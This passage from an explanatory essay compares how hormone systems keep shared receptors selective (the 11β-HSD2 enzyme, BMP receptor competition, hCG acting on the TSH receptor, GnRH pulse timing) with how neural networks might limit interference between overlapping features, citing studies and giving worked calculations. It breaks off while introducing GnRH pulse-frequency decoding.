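Funder (2017), in *Aldosterone and Mineralocorticoid Receptors*, attributes the mineralocorticoid receptor's lack of selectivity to its evolutionary history. The receptor evolved millions of years before aldosterone, and its original ligand was probably cortisol. The receptor also binds progesterone and at least two other steroids strongly.

If aldosterone has concentration A and cortisol C, aldosterone's share of the occupied receptors is

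(A/K_A) / (A/K_A + C/K_C)

where K_A and K_C are the dissociation constants. Human blood contains about 1,000 times as much cortisol as aldosterone. About 95% of the cortisol is attached to blood proteins, compared with half of the aldosterone, so the excess of free cortisol is about a hundredfold. With equal constants, aldosterone would hold 1/101 of the occupied receptors, or about 1%.

*Brain mineralocorticoid receptor in health and disease* reports that aldosterone leaves the receptor more slowly than cortisol and activates it more strongly. In *Human and zebrafish mineralocorticoid receptors reporter cell assays*, the human receptor reached half its maximum activation at 0.7 nM of aldosterone, compared with 3.5 nM of cortisol. If this fivefold difference replaces the equal constants in the formula, aldosterone's share rises only to about 5%.

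Most of the selectivity comes from 11β-HSD2, an enzyme in the kidney cells that respond to aldosterone. It leaves aldosterone intact but converts cortisol into cortisone, which does not activate the receptor. Funder and colleagues published this explanation in 1988, and a second group published similar evidence the same year.

Funder estimates that the enzyme lowers cortisol in these cells about tenfold. That still leaves ten times as much cortisol as aldosterone, so Funder proposes a second mechanism. The enzyme produces a molecule of NADH, a carrier of chemical energy, for each cortisol molecule it converts, and high NADH seems to keep cortisol-bound receptors inactive. Cortisol would then occupy receptors without activating them, much as antagonist odorants do in the nose.

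The table shows how the effects of the two mechanisms differ by giving the share of all receptors that are active before and after a fivefold rise in aldosterone. It assumes that free cortisol is 20 nM, both dissociation constants are 1 nM, and any bound receptor is active unless something silences it.

| Protection in the cell | Active with 0.2 nM aldosterone | Active with 1 nM aldosterone |
|---|---|---|
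| None | 95% | 95% |
| Enzyme removes nine-tenths of the cortisol | 69% | 75% |
| Cortisol-bound receptors are silent | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 6% | 25% |

If nothing protects the receptors from cortisol, a rise in aldosterone has no detectable effect on the response. Silencing cortisol-bound receptors makes the response depend on aldosterone alone, but it stays weak because cortisol still occupies most of the receptors. Removing cortisol frees receptors for aldosterone.

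The second mechanism may be unnecessary if the enzyme removes far more than nine-tenths of the cortisol. Stasinopoulos, Khan and colleagues mapped the hormones in slices of mouse kidney (*Localisation of corticosteroids in male mouse kidney by mass spectrometry imaging*, 2026). Mice use corticosterone instead of cortisol, and their blood contains 10 to 100 times as much corticosterone as aldosterone. But in some areas of the kidney, the team found about ten times as much aldosterone as corticosterone. At that ratio, aldosterone would occupy about 91% of the occupied receptors without any silencing.

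The method is only semi-quantitative and could not resolve single cells. The team also collected the kidneys in the morning, when corticosterone in mice is lowest. The images show that hormone levels in blood are a poor guide to levels in tissue, but given these limits, they do not show how much cortisol reaches the receptor in a human kidney cell.

### When the protection fails

Liquorice contains a substance that the body turns into glycyrrhetinic acid, which blocks 11β-HSD2. In *Liquorice ingestion attenuates vasodilatation via exogenous nitric oxide donor*, 22 people ate liquorice for two weeks. The ratio of cortisone products to cortisol products in their urine fell from 0.70 to 0.31, which shows that the enzyme was converting less cortisol. Their blood potassium fell slightly, as it would with too much aldosterone. Their aldosterone had also fallen, but cortisol was keeping the aldosterone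 receptors active.

Larger amounts can be dangerous. *Liquorice Intoxication Can Lead to Cardiac Arrest!* describes a patient whose potassium had dropped to 1.65 millimoles per litre, less than half the lower limit of normal.

Liquorice is an imperfect test of the enzyme's role because glycyrrhetinic acid also activates the receptor directly, as Sabbadin, Graziani and colleagues (2024) note in *Pseudohyperaldosteronism Due to Licorice*. An inherited disease called apparent mineralocorticoid excess is a cleaner test. People with the disease lack a working gene for the enzyme and develop severe high blood pressure with low aldosterone. Suppressing the hormonal signals that drive cortisol production can lower their blood pressure, which points to cortisol as the cause. About a hundred cases have been described worldwide, according to *Adrenal causes of endocrine hypertension in childhood or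 adolescence*.

Too much cortisol, as in Cushing's syndrome, can also overwhelm a healthy 11β-HSD2 enzyme. *The Pathophysiology and Treatment of Hypertension in Patients With Cushing's Syndrome* attributes part of the syndrome's high blood pressure to this. *Getting to the heart of intracellular glucocorticoid regeneration* describes the enzyme as having high affinity and low capacity, so it works well at low cortisol concentrations but soon reaches its maximum rate as they rise.

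A simple model shows what this can do. Suppose cortisol enters a cell in proportion to the difference between its concentrations outside and inside, and the enzyme removes it at the rate

VC / (K_M + C)

where C is the concentration inside, V is the top speed and K_M is the concentration at which the enzyme runs at half that speed. Let K_M be 1 nM, and choose V so that 20 nM outside leaves 2 nM inside. If the concentration outside doubles to 40 nM, the concentration inside rises more than sevenfold, to about 15 nM. With a K_M of 20 nM it would rise only to 4.4 nM, so how suddenly the protection fails depends on how close the enzyme already is to its limit.

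Some cells, such as those in one early stretch of the kidney's tubules, have the receptor but not the enzyme. *Regulators of Epithelial Sodium Channels in Aldosterone-Sensitive Distal Nephrons (ASDN)* reports that aldosterone has no evident effect in that stretch. Intercalated cells, also in the kidney, keep their receptors inactive by attaching a phosphate group to them. The hormone angiotensin causes these cells to remove the phosphate, after which either aldosterone or cortisol can activate the receptor. Angiotensin therefore controls whether the receptor can respond at all, whereas 11β-HSD2 controls which hormone reaches it.

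Heart muscle cells also lack the enzyme, and researchers disagree about what cortisol does there. Funder argues that it normally occupies the cells' mineralocorticoid receptors without activating them, but activates them when tissue is damaged. In isolated rat hearts whose blood supply had been cut off and then restored, low doses of cortisol increased the damage. A drug that blocks the mineralocorticoid receptor reversed this effect, but one that blocks cortisol's own receptor did not. The review *Aldosterone* instead holds that ordinary or stress-induced rises in cortisol can activate the receptors in cells without the enzyme. Cortisol also activated the human receptor to 86% of aldosterone's maximum in the reporter cells, so if it leaves the receptor inactive in some cells, that must depend on conditions inside them.

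### Other ways to separate hormones

Tissues also differ in which receptors they carry. Cortisol's own receptor, the glucocorticoid receptor, is abundant in most tissues. *Aldosterone synthase inhibitors* describes the mineralocorticoid receptor as restricted to certain tissues, including parts of the kidney and the hippocampus in the brain. Most cells can therefore respond to cortisol but not to aldosterone. Even where both hormones are present, aldosterone barely interferes with cortisol's receptor, because that receptor binds each hormone with a dissociation constant of 20 to 65 nM. At a concentration of 0.2 nM, aldosterone alone would occupy at most 1% of these receptors.

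Other cells change what a receptor recognises by pairing it with a partner protein. According to *Targeting Adrenomedullin in Oncology*, a family of hormones acts through two related proteins, the calcitonin receptor and the calcitonin-like receptor. Their partners are three proteins called RAMPs. *Calcitonin Gene-Related Peptide Systemic Effects* reports that the calcitonin-like receptor responds best to CGRP, a peptide that widens blood vessels, when paired with RAMP1, and to a related hormone, adrenomedullin, when paired with RAMP2. With RAMP3 it responds to adrenomedullin and, more weakly, to CGRP. The calcitonin receptor works without a partner, but pairing it with any RAMP makes it sensitive to amylin, a hormone that the pancreas releases along with insulin. The two receptor proteins and three RAMPs therefore produce seven receptors.

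These receptors are hard to study separately. *The Concise Guide to PHARMACOLOGY 2025/26* warns that cells engineered to make the calcitonin receptor with a RAMP probably also contain calcitonin receptors without a RAMP. Calcitonin can strongly activate such cells even though it binds poorly to the paired form. An experiment that mixes the two forms can therefore make the paired receptor look less selective than it is.

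The receptors for insulin and for IGF-1, a hormone that promotes growth, each consist of two matching halves. A cell that makes both kinds of half also assembles hybrids with one of each. *Molecular Characterisation of Long-Acting Insulin Analogues in Comparison with Human Insulin* reports that IGF-1 binds two versions of the hybrid about 61 and 82 times as strongly as insulin does. At equal concentrations, insulin would hold less than 2% of the occupied hybrids, so hybrids in practice act as IGF-1 receptors.

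If receptor halves pair at random, the fraction of insulin-receptor halves that end up in hybrids equals the IGF-1 receptor's share of all the halves. In a cell with three IGF-1-receptor halves for every insulin-receptor half, three-quarters of the insulin-receptor halves would end up in hybrids. *Recent developments in the structural characterisation of the IR and IGF1R* reports that hybrids outnumber both ordinary receptors in muscle, fat and the heart. Hybrids are also more common in type 2 diabetes, but this association does not show that they cause insulin resistance, and their role in the body is poorly understood.

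Binding proteins in blood separate hormones before they reach any cell. Deoxycorticosterone, another adrenal steroid, binds the mineralocorticoid receptor about as strongly as aldosterone and circulates at a similar total concentration. But blood proteins bind 94 to 99% of deoxycorticosterone and only half of aldosterone, so the free concentration of deoxycorticosterone is between an eighth and a fiftieth of aldosterone's. This agrees well with its measured potency in the body, which Funder gives as a tenth to a fortieth of aldosterone's for the same dose. A binding protein lowers the free concentration for every tissue at once, unlike an enzyme inside particular cells.

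### Interference that appears only at high concentrations

A hormone that has little effect on another hormone's receptor at ordinary concentrations can still activate it at very high ones. Suppose a hormone binds its own receptor 800 times as strongly as it binds another hormone's receptor. At very low concentrations, the share of its own receptors it occupies is 800 times the share it occupies of the other's. At a concentration high enough to occupy half of the other receptors, it occupies nearly all of its own, so the ratio falls to about 2. *Calculation and Visualization of Binding Equilibria in Protein Studies* shows the same loss of specificity in a model with limited amounts of both receptors.

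The pregnancy hormone hCG, for example, shares one of its two protein chains with TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and weakly activates the TSH receptor. *Update on the Risk Factors for Thyroid Dysfunction in Pregnancy* reports that hCG peaks between weeks 8 and 10 of pregnancy, and that up to 15% of healthy women have unusually low TSH in the first three months.

When hCG stimulates the thyroid, thyroid hormone rises and the pituitary releases less TSH, which helps correct the rise. If the thyroid's total stimulation is T + wH, where T is TSH, H is hCG and w is the small effect of hCG relative to TSH, a fall in T can cancel wH until T reaches zero. Beyond that point, more hCG produces excess thyroid hormone.

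*Maternal thyroid function in multiple pregnancies* summarises measurements by Lockwood and colleagues that fit this sequence. When hCG exceeded 200,000 international units per litre, TSH was very low in 67% of women, free thyroxine (the main thyroid hormone) was raised in 32% of samples, and only 6% of women had symptoms. Above 400,000 units, TSH was very low in every case and thyroxine was high in 80% of samples.

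Severe cases of thyroid overactivity occur in molar pregnancies, in which abnormal placental tissue can produce very large amounts of hCG. *Hyperthyroidism in gestational trophoblastic disease* reports that removing the tissue ends the overactivity quickly. The form of hCG seems to matter as well as the amount. In experiments described in *TSH and Thyrotropic Agonists*, blood serum from women with trophoblastic diseases such as molar pregnancy had enhanced thyroid-stimulating activity in cells with the human TSH receptor. Serum from normal pregnancies had the stronger effect in cells with hCG's own receptor.

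Progesterone, which also rises in pregnancy, blocks aldosterone's receptor. The kidney then loses sodium, and aldosterone rises three- to tenfold in response. In people with one rare mutation, progesterone activates the receptor instead of blocking it. They develop high blood pressure early in life, and pregnancy makes it much worse because the extra progesterone activates the receptor further.

### What a gate can remove

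These mechanisms can be added to the earlier equation for receptors. For cell type a, let

r = φ(WₐGₐc)

where c holds the free concentrations in the blood. Gₐ is a diagonal table that multiplies each concentration by the fraction that gets past the cell's enzymes. In a protected kidney cell, the entry for aldosterone is about 1, while the entry for cortisol is 0.1 or less. Missing receptors and partner proteins change Wₐ, and binding proteins change c for every cell. This simplified equation leaves out the silencing of bound receptors.

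Two hormones can therefore have nearly identical columns in W without much interference, provided the cell removes one of them before it reaches the receptor. The sharing can also persist for a long time. Funder points out that the mineralocorticoid receptor could have evolved to stop recognising cortisol, but it did not. Removing cortisol before it reaches the receptor already prevents most of the harm, which would weaken the selection pressure to change the receptor.

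An enzyme can remove cortisol alone, but a gate on a network's activation vector acts on the sum of its features. Suppose two features each have strength 1, and their directions are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.5. Reading the first feature along its own direction gives 1.5, of which 0.5 is interference from the second. If the gate multiplies the whole vector by 0.1, the reading falls to 0.15, but a third of it is still interference.

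Attention can do better, and resembles 11β-HSD2 more closely, when the features belong to different words, because their vectors are still separate. If one word carries the first feature, another carries the second, and attention gives each a weight of one half, the readout is 0.5 from the first word plus 0.25 of interference from the second. A gate that multiplies only the second word's vector by 0.1 lowers the interference to 0.025 and leaves the first word's contribution unchanged.

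The feed-forward layers of many language models, often called MLP layers, contain another kind of gate. Each unit multiplies one reading of the activation vector by a second reading. When the second is close to zero, it can shut the unit off completely, as the phosphate group does to the receptors of intercalated cells. A hypothetical unit detects function arguments in code along a direction that overlaps with a feature for family arguments. If its gate opens only in code, the overlap does no harm in a story about a quarrel, even though the family-arguments feature is strongly active.

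The hypothesis is that networks also contain pairs of features that overlap strongly at a readout but interfere little, because context keeps one of them from reaching the readout. If so, a map of the overlaps alone would overestimate the interference.

### Evidence from gated attention

Standard attention averages value vectors together, including any interference they contain. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) adds gates that shrink some value vectors before the averaging. One gate depends only on a vector's length, and another on its position along a learned direction.

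In an artificial task, a single attention head read 64 items, each carrying one feature, and had to report which of 16 relevant features were present. There were up to eight times as many features as dimensions. When the attention scores could not depend on an item's content, the ordinary head's errors grew rapidly as this ratio rose, while the head with the length-based gate did almost as well as one that never received the irrelevant items. When the scores could depend on content, ordinary attention acted as a gate itself by putting almost all its weight on the relevant items, so the length-based gate had no advantage.

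Wang also trained language models with and without gates, and then added interference to the shortest quarter of the value vectors in each head. The interference consisted of value vectors borrowed from other texts. These are the increases in the loss for models with 124 million parameters, where a dose of 1 equals the median length of a head's value vectors:

| Model | Attention on the altered vectors | Dose 0.4 | Dose 0.8 |
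|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 36% | 0.110 | 2.63 |
| Gate based on length | 44% | 0.042 | 4.40 |
| Gate based on a learned direction | 22% | 0.029 | 0.26 |
| No gate, but attention can select nothing | 20% | 0.021 | 0.13 |

At the lower dose, the length-based gate reduced the damage even though its model attended more to the altered vectors, which is good evidence of filtering. The last model has no filter and did well by attending less to the altered material. The other gate's advantage may also come partly from lower attention to that material, so a smaller loss alone does not show that a gate removed interference.

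The gates' failures also resemble those of the hormone system. At the higher dose, the length-based gate did worse than no gate because the interference made the vectors long enough to pass. The direction-based gate failed when Wang added interference along the direction it had learned, somewhat as liquorice inhibits the enzyme by acting on it directly.

These results come from one trained copy of each model, and Wang built the gates in. They show that gates can protect a readout from interference, but not that ordinary training makes two particular features share a direction because a gate separates them. Wang did not track specific pairs of features, and the experiments tested attention, so the hypothesis about MLP layers still has no direct support.

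*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) offers a weaker hint that context controls what a readout receives. In its tests, a word with several meanings matched the feature for a concept better when the surrounding text fitted that concept. This effect could reduce interference between meanings, but the tests do not show that a gate caused it or that the features overlapped.

*Signal in the Noise* (2025) found that one feature can interfere with another. Inserting words associated with an overlapping but unrelated feature sometimes strengthened the target feature more than inserting random words did, and some of the same feature pairs appeared in several models. The paper traced these pairs from the cases with the strongest effects, so they do not show how common such interference is.

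*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) studied a toy model of "interference weights", which are connections between features that exist only because the features share dimensions. Keeping the connections its method ranked most useful and setting the rest to zero could reduce the loss below that of the full model. At least some of the removed connections were therefore harmful, and a fully effective gate would have prevented that harm.

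### Gating or rare overlap

Even without a gate, features can overlap harmlessly if they rarely occur together and a threshold removes the remaining interference, as in the two-feature code. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that this makes mutually exclusive features, such as particular sequences of words, well suited to superposition. Prieto and colleagues found that thresholds can work alongside helpful overlap between features that tend to occur together, though they do not fully explain when each matters most.

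If a gate prevents interference, changing the strength of the competing feature should barely affect the output while the gate is closed, even though the feature is active and its direction overlaps with the readout. Forcing the gate open without changing either feature should make the interference appear, much as blocking 11β-HSD2 exposes the mineralocorticoid receptor to cortisol already in the blood. If the output stays the same, something other than the gate was preventing the interference.

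## How combinations of signalling proteins select particular cells

A protected kidney cell destroys the hormone that would wrongly activate its shared receptor. Other cells use shared receptors to respond to particular mixtures of signals that compete for them. The best-studied case is the bone morphogenetic proteins (BMPs), which guide the development of nearly every tissue, not just bone.

BMPs mostly act on cells near their source, so they are not classical hormones. However, *Human iPSCs as Model Systems for BMP-Related Rare Diseases* reports that almost all BMPs also circulate in the blood at levels high enough to have effects, including BMP9 from the liver and BMP10 from the heart. The same protein family also contains true hormones. Activin raises the pituitary's release of a hormone that controls the ovaries and testes, inhibin lowers it, and anti-Müllerian hormone keeps male embryos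 from developing a uterus. BMPs are relevant here because many kinds of cells are exposed to the same mixture of them and respond differently.

### Many ligands with one output

Mammals have more than ten BMPs, four type I receptors and three type II receptors. An active complex contains one BMP, two type I receptors and two type II receptors, and most BMPs can bind several combinations of receptors. Every active complex has the same effect inside the cell, attaching phosphate groups to the proteins SMAD1, SMAD5 and SMAD8, which then enter the nucleus and turn genes on. The level of active SMADs therefore does not show which BMP caused it.

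*Combinatorial Signal Perception in the BMP Pathway* (Antebi, Linton and colleagues, 2017) measured this output in mouse mammary cells that make a fluorescent protein when the SMADs are active. The researchers combined BMP4 with three other members of the family over a thousandfold range of concentrations. BMP4 and BMP9 acted additively, as if interchangeable. GDF5 reduced the response to BMP4, so the output roughly followed the ratio of the two concentrations. BMP4 and BMP10 each activated the cells, but at high concentrations the two together produced a weaker response than either alone.

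The same patterns appeared in the SMADs within 20 minutes, before changes in gene activity could have had much effect. They also persisted when the team suppressed several other proteins that regulate the pathway, one at a time. Both findings suggest that the patterns arise at the receptors.

### How competition produces different responses

Su, Murugan and colleagues (2022), in *Ligand-receptor promiscuity enables cellular addressing*, modelled the competition with complexes of only three parts: a ligand i, a type I receptor j and a type II receptor k. The number of such complexes on a cell is

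Tᵢⱼₖ = KᵢⱼₖLᵢAⱼBₖ

where Lᵢ is the concentration of the ligand, Aⱼ and Bₖ are the numbers of receptors still free, and Kᵢⱼₖ is the affinity, which sets how readily the three parts bind. The cell's response is the weighted sum

S = Σ eᵢⱼₖTᵢⱼₖ

where eᵢⱼₖ is the activity of the complex, meaning how strongly it acts on the SMADs. Affinities and activities belong to the molecules and are the same in every cell. Cells differ only in how many receptors of each type they have. A receptor in one complex is unavailable to the others, so the ligands compete.

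A small example shows how much the receptors matter. Suppose there are two type I receptors, P and Q, and plenty of a single type II receptor. Ligand 1 binds P nine times as strongly as ligand 2 does, but its complex with P has an activity of only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for ligand 2. On Q the two ligands swap roles. If the ligands are concentrated enough to occupy every type I receptor, three kinds of cell respond as follows:

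| Receptors on the cell | Ligand 1 alone | Ligand 2 alone | Both, equally concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| P and Q | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

The first cell detects ligand 2 and the second detects ligand 1, but each responds only weakly to the mixture. The third responds to either ligand alone but much less to the two together, as the mammary cells do with BMP4 and BMP10.

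If each ligand instead bound more strongly to the receptor it activates well, the mixture would produce 0.82 in each of the first two cells and 1.64 in the third. The third cell would then respond most strongly to the two ligands together. Antebi and colleagues found this fourth kind of response in a similar model before they saw it in an experiment. In the experiment, BMP4 and BMP9, which are additive in mammary cells, activated mouse embryonic stem cells most strongly in combination.

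### How many cell types two ligands can address

Su and colleagues used the term "addressing" for the selective activation of particular cell types by particular mixtures. In their simulations, each of two ligands could have one of three concentrations, giving eight mixtures besides the one with both at the lowest level. To address N cell types separately, they chose N mixtures and searched for affinities, activities and receptor numbers that would let each mixture activate only its own cell type.

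A crosstalk matrix records how strongly each cell type responds to each mixture, with one row per mixture and one column per cell type. Suppose mixture 1 is meant for cell type A and produces responses of 0.8 in A and 0.1 in B, while mixture 2 is meant for B and produces 0.4 in A and 0.9 in B. The distinguishability is the lowest intended response divided by the highest unintended one, or 0.8/0.4 = 2. A distinguishability below 1 means that at least one unintended response is stronger than an intended one. If mixture 2 were meant for both cell types, the same four responses would give 0.4/0.1 = 4, because 0.4 would be an intended response and 0.1 the only unintended one.

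The alternative is one-to-one pairing, in which each ligand has a receptor of its own. Far from saturation, a cell's response is then L₁Q₁ + L₂Q₂, where each Q is the number of receptors times their activity. This is the dot product of the mixture with the cell's receptor profile. None of these numbers can be negative, so all mixtures and profiles lie within a right angle, as the columns of a nonnegative sensing matrix do in a nose with two receptors. Spreading N of them evenly leaves 90/(N − 1) degrees between neighbours and gives a distinguishability of

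D = 1/cos(90°/(N − 1))

One-to-one pairing separates two cell types perfectly, but for three its distinguishability is only 1.41. A computer search did not find a better one-to-one system. With shared receptors, the best system for three cell types had a distinguishability above 45, even with only two receptors of each type, as in fruit flies. That system used each ligand alone and both together at full strength.

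| Cell types addressed | One-to-one pairing | Two type I and two type II receptors | Four type I and three type II receptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | above 4 | above 10 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 3.6 | above 4 |
| 8 | 1.03 | no advantage found | 1.5 |

Su and colleagues note that twofold changes in a signalling pathway can alter which type of cell a developing cell becomes. If a distinguishability of 2 is enough, two ligands could address five cell types with the fly's number of receptors and six with the mammal's. The comparison with a one-to-one design holds the number of ligands fixed but not the number of receptors, so it does not isolate the effect of sharing. But extra receptors would be useless in the one-to-one design because they would have no ligand to bind.

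Shared receptors also allow more freedom in selecting groups of cells. Three cell types can form seven groups, and in one simulated system every group has a mixture that activates it. In others, no mixture activates all three cell types together. This can't happen with one-to-one pairing, because enough of both ligands activates every cell.

Real cells of one type vary in their receptor numbers. Su and colleagues added random variation to these numbers, with a standard deviation of half the mean. In the five-type fly system, an intended response still exceeded an unintended one 98% of the time if all receptors on a cell varied together, and 94% if they varied independently. For eight cell types with the mammal's receptors, the figures were 98% and 89%. Independent variation reduces selectivity more because it changes the proportions of the receptors, and those proportions distinguish one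 cell type from another.

Some sets of molecules are much better than others for addressing cells. Across 65,536 combinations of high and low affinities and activities, the calculated mutual information between mixtures and responses ranged from 0.32 to 1.91 bits. In the worst set, all cell types responded additively and differed only in sensitivity. The best sets tended to combine strong binding with weak activity, and a receptor pair that was active with one ligand tended to be inactive with the other. Optimizing for these two patterns alone also increased the mutual information.

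The example with P and Q helps explain why. For only a third cell type to respond to the mixture of both ligands, the P and Q cells must stay inactive when they meet it. This happens only if the less active ligand outcompetes the other in each cell, which is the kind of antagonism found in the nose. The third cell type can detect the mixture if ligand 1 alone forms a tight but inactive complex. Ligand 2 then takes one of the receptors in that complex and pushes ligand 1 into a looser, active complex.

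### What happens in living cells

These numbers come from simulations in which the researchers could choose the molecules freely. Su and colleagues also tested real BMPs on five cell lines: ordinary mammary cells, three altered versions of them and embryonic stem cells. Six mixtures of BMP2 and BMP9 activated six different groups of these lines. A line counted as active if it exceeded half its own maximum. Only one mixture activated mainly a single line. The experiment shows that mixtures can select groups of cells, but it does not reproduce the simulations' result that five cell types can each be activated separately. In three lines tested with BMP9 and BMP10, five mixtures activated five different groups, two of which were single lines.

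Su and colleagues used BMP concentrations of up to 1,000 nanograms per millilitre, while blood typically contains 0.1 to 10. Levels next to the cells that release BMPs are probably higher than in blood, but Su and colleagues do not claim that the body selects cells in this way.

The evidence is stronger that receptors determine how ligands combine. Antebi and colleagues altered the receptors of the mammary cells and measured the same pairs again:

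| Ligands | Ordinary mammary cells | Change in receptors | Response after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMP4 and BMP9 | Additive | Less of the receptor BMPR2 | BMP4 reduces the response to BMP9 |
| BMP4 and GDF5 | GDF5 reduces the response to BMP4 | BMPR1B added | Additive |
| BMP4 and BMP10 | Weaker together than alone | ACVRL1 added | Additive |

In the last two cases, GDF5 or BMP10 binds preferentially to the added receptor, so it no longer has to compete with BMP4 for the other receptors.

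*The context-dependent, combinatorial logic of BMP signaling* (Klumpe, Langley and colleagues, 2022) extended the measurements to all 45 pairs of ten ligands, in the mammary cells, five versions of those cells with altered receptors, and stem cells. Most pairs had additive effects, but ligands that seemed identical when tested alone could differ when combined with others. BMP4, BMP5 and BMP6 all activated mammary cells strongly. Replacing BMP5 with BMP6 made no difference, whichever other ligand was present, but replacing it with BMP4 did when the other ligand was BMP10 or one of the GDFs.

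Klumpe and colleagues grouped ligands that could replace one another. The ligands formed five groups in ordinary mammary cells, but adding the receptor BMPR1B made eight of the ten equivalent. BMP9 strengthened the effect of BMP2 and BMP4 in stem cells but weakened it in mammary cells with little of the receptor ACVR1. The groups may also explain why, in mouse embryos, BMP9 can replace BMP10 in developing blood vessels but not in the heart. In the cell lines, BMP9 could replace BMP10 only when the receptor ACVRL1 was present, and the vessels have that receptor while the heart does not.

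Klumpe and colleagues also fitted essentially the same model as Su's to their data. Many complexes in the best fits had strong affinity and weak activity, or the reverse, the pattern that favours addressing. But nine different sets of values fitted the data, though many of the values were similar across sets. Klumpe and colleagues also inferred the activities from the cells' responses rather than measuring them directly.

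The body may have only a limited number of distinct receptor profiles. In *Combinatorial expression motifs in signaling pathways*, Granados, Kanrar and Elowitz (2024) used messenger RNA to profile the wider receptor family that includes the BMP receptors. Across 622 mouse cell states, they found only about 30 recurring profiles. Fourteen of these appeared in unrelated cells. Heart muscle cells, for instance, shared one with cells from the kidney and the tongue. If receptors alone determined the response, no mixture of ligands could activate one of these cells without activating the others that share its profile.

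The principle may extend beyond receptors. *Contextual Computation by Competitive Protein Dimerization Networks* (Parres-Gold, Levine and colleagues, 2025) simulated proteins that pair up inside cells. In one network, a certain pair formed only when both input proteins were present. Changing the amounts of the other proteins made the same pair form only when both inputs were absent.

### Different readers of one activation vector

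Whether overlap between signals is harmful depends on the cell receiving them. BMP10 suppresses the response to BMP4 in ordinary mammary cells but not once the cells carry ACVRL1, even though the two ligands and their affinities stay the same.

In a neural network, the readers of an activation vector h include attention heads, neurons in later layers and the final output step. Each first takes dot products of h with its own directions. If these directions are the columns of a matrix V, the reader receives VᵀWf, so its interference comes from unwanted entries in VᵀW. The overlaps between feature directions are in WᵀW. Shi and colleagues keep VᵀW and WᵀW separate, but many definitions of interference use only WᵀW. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026), for example, counts the overlap of each feature's direction with the others, which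 is correct for a reader that uses the feature's own direction. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues contains only such readers, so it cannot show which matrix predicts errors better.

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which overlap by 0.8. Three readers can still treat them quite differently:

| Readout direction | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 |
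|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| (1, −4/3) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1/3) | 1 | 1 |

The first reader often responds to feature 2 as if it were feature 1. The second responds only to feature 1, but its longer direction amplifies noise by two-thirds. The third does not distinguish between the features, which is acceptable if its task treats them the same way, such as detecting a Romance language when the features represent French and Spanish. A reader using (1, 1) also completely mixes features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though those features do not overlap.

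When features far outnumber dimensions, a readout direction cannot be at right angles to every feature except the one it reads. In m dimensions, it can usually be at right angles to m − 1 other features, which is 299 of the 9,999 others in the earlier example with 300 channels. One head could use a direction at right angles to the features most often active alongside the one it reads, and another head could use a direction that excludes a different set.

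The hypothesis is that VᵀW will predict a network's errors better than WᵀW, and that the same two features in the same activation vector will interfere at one head or layer but not at another. Heads have different weights, so they will produce different outputs from the same vector, but it is uncertain whether training arranges each head's weights to avoid the overlaps that would harm its output.

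The analogy with BMPs is limited because the ligands reach each cell as separate molecules and each cell has its own receptors, so one cell may distinguish two mixtures that another cannot. Heads in the same layer all start from the same h, so if two combinations of features produce identical vectors, no readout direction can separate them.

In theory, the two tables can disagree sharply. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that nearly parallel features can remain readable. In this extreme case, the entries of WᵀW are large but the unwanted entries of VᵀW are small. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the final readout of language models. It argues that a model can carry a lot of variation in directions that barely affect its output, and predicts that the directions with the most variance will be roughly independent of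 those the readout uses. Such variation could still affect other layers. The argument is about how much each direction affects the output, not which table better predicts errors.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) scores pairs of latents in sparse autoencoders by multiplying the overlap of their directions by how often both are active and by the average product of their values when they are. Two latents with an overlap of 0.5 that are active together in 1% of inputs, with an average product of 1, score 0.005. A pair with an overlap of 0.1 and the same average product that is active together in 20% of inputs scores 0.02, four times as much.

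Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Tightly constrained autoencoders, such as those that must read each latent along the direction that stores it, reduced overlap mainly among latents that were active together. More of that overlap could remain when the encoder had its own directions or other ways to compensate. This fits the idea that a flexible reader can work despite overlap. But the reader here was an encoder the researchers added, so the result does not show how the language model's own heads behave. It also suggests that VᵀW will be a poor guide unless it accounts for which features occur together.

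*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) starts from the opposite concern, that changing one feature also alters the influence of others with similar directions, and studies how reducing this alignment isolates the change. The two views are compatible. Editing a feature changes h for every later component that reads it, and some of those components may respond to features with similar directions. Keeping WᵀW small is a sensible precaution when nobody knows what all those components do.

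If trained readers mostly use directions close to those of the features, the two tables will be nearly the same and VᵀW will have little advantage. Both tables depend on estimated feature directions, which are often wrong, but VᵀW is harder to measure because it also requires knowing what a reader receives. A head several layers later receives h only after other layers have added to it and it has been normalized, so the head's weights alone do not determine how it reads the original features.

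## Using timing to carry several messages in one channel

In the BMP system, a cell's response depends on which signals arrive together and which receptors the cell carries. Some cells also respond differently to the same hormone acting on the same type of receptor, depending on how the hormone's concentration changes over time.

### GnRH and the speed of its pulses

Gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH) travels from the hypothalamus to the pituitary through the short blood vessels that connect them. There, one type of cell responds by making two hormones, LH and FSH, which control the ovaries and testes. Both hormones contain the same α chain, but their β chains, LHβ and FSHβ, differ and give each hormone its own effect.

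The hypothalamus releases GnRH in pulses lasting a few minutes. *Molecular Mechanisms of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Signaling* reports that in women the pulses come about every 90 minutes before ovulation and shortly after it, but only every six hours later in the cycle. In Ernst Knobil's experiments, monkeys with a damaged hypothalamus stopped releasing LH and FSH. Hourly pulses of GnRH restored both hormones, but a constant supply did not. Slowing the pulses to one every three hours lowered LH and raised FSH.

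A cell could detect the rhythm if the steps inside it work at different speeds. A simple model of one step is

τ dy/dt = x − y

where x is the input, y is the step's activity and τ is its time constant. With a small τ, the activity follows every pulse. With a large τ, it smooths the pulses out, which engineers call low-pass filtering. Smoothing alone is not enough, because the long-run average of y equals the average of x, however the dose is spread over time. The cell also needs a nonlinear step. Fletcher, Clément and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting Frequency Responses to Dose-Conserved Pulsatile Input Signals in Simple Cell Signaling*, use small models to study how the same dose can produce different outputs when its timing changes.

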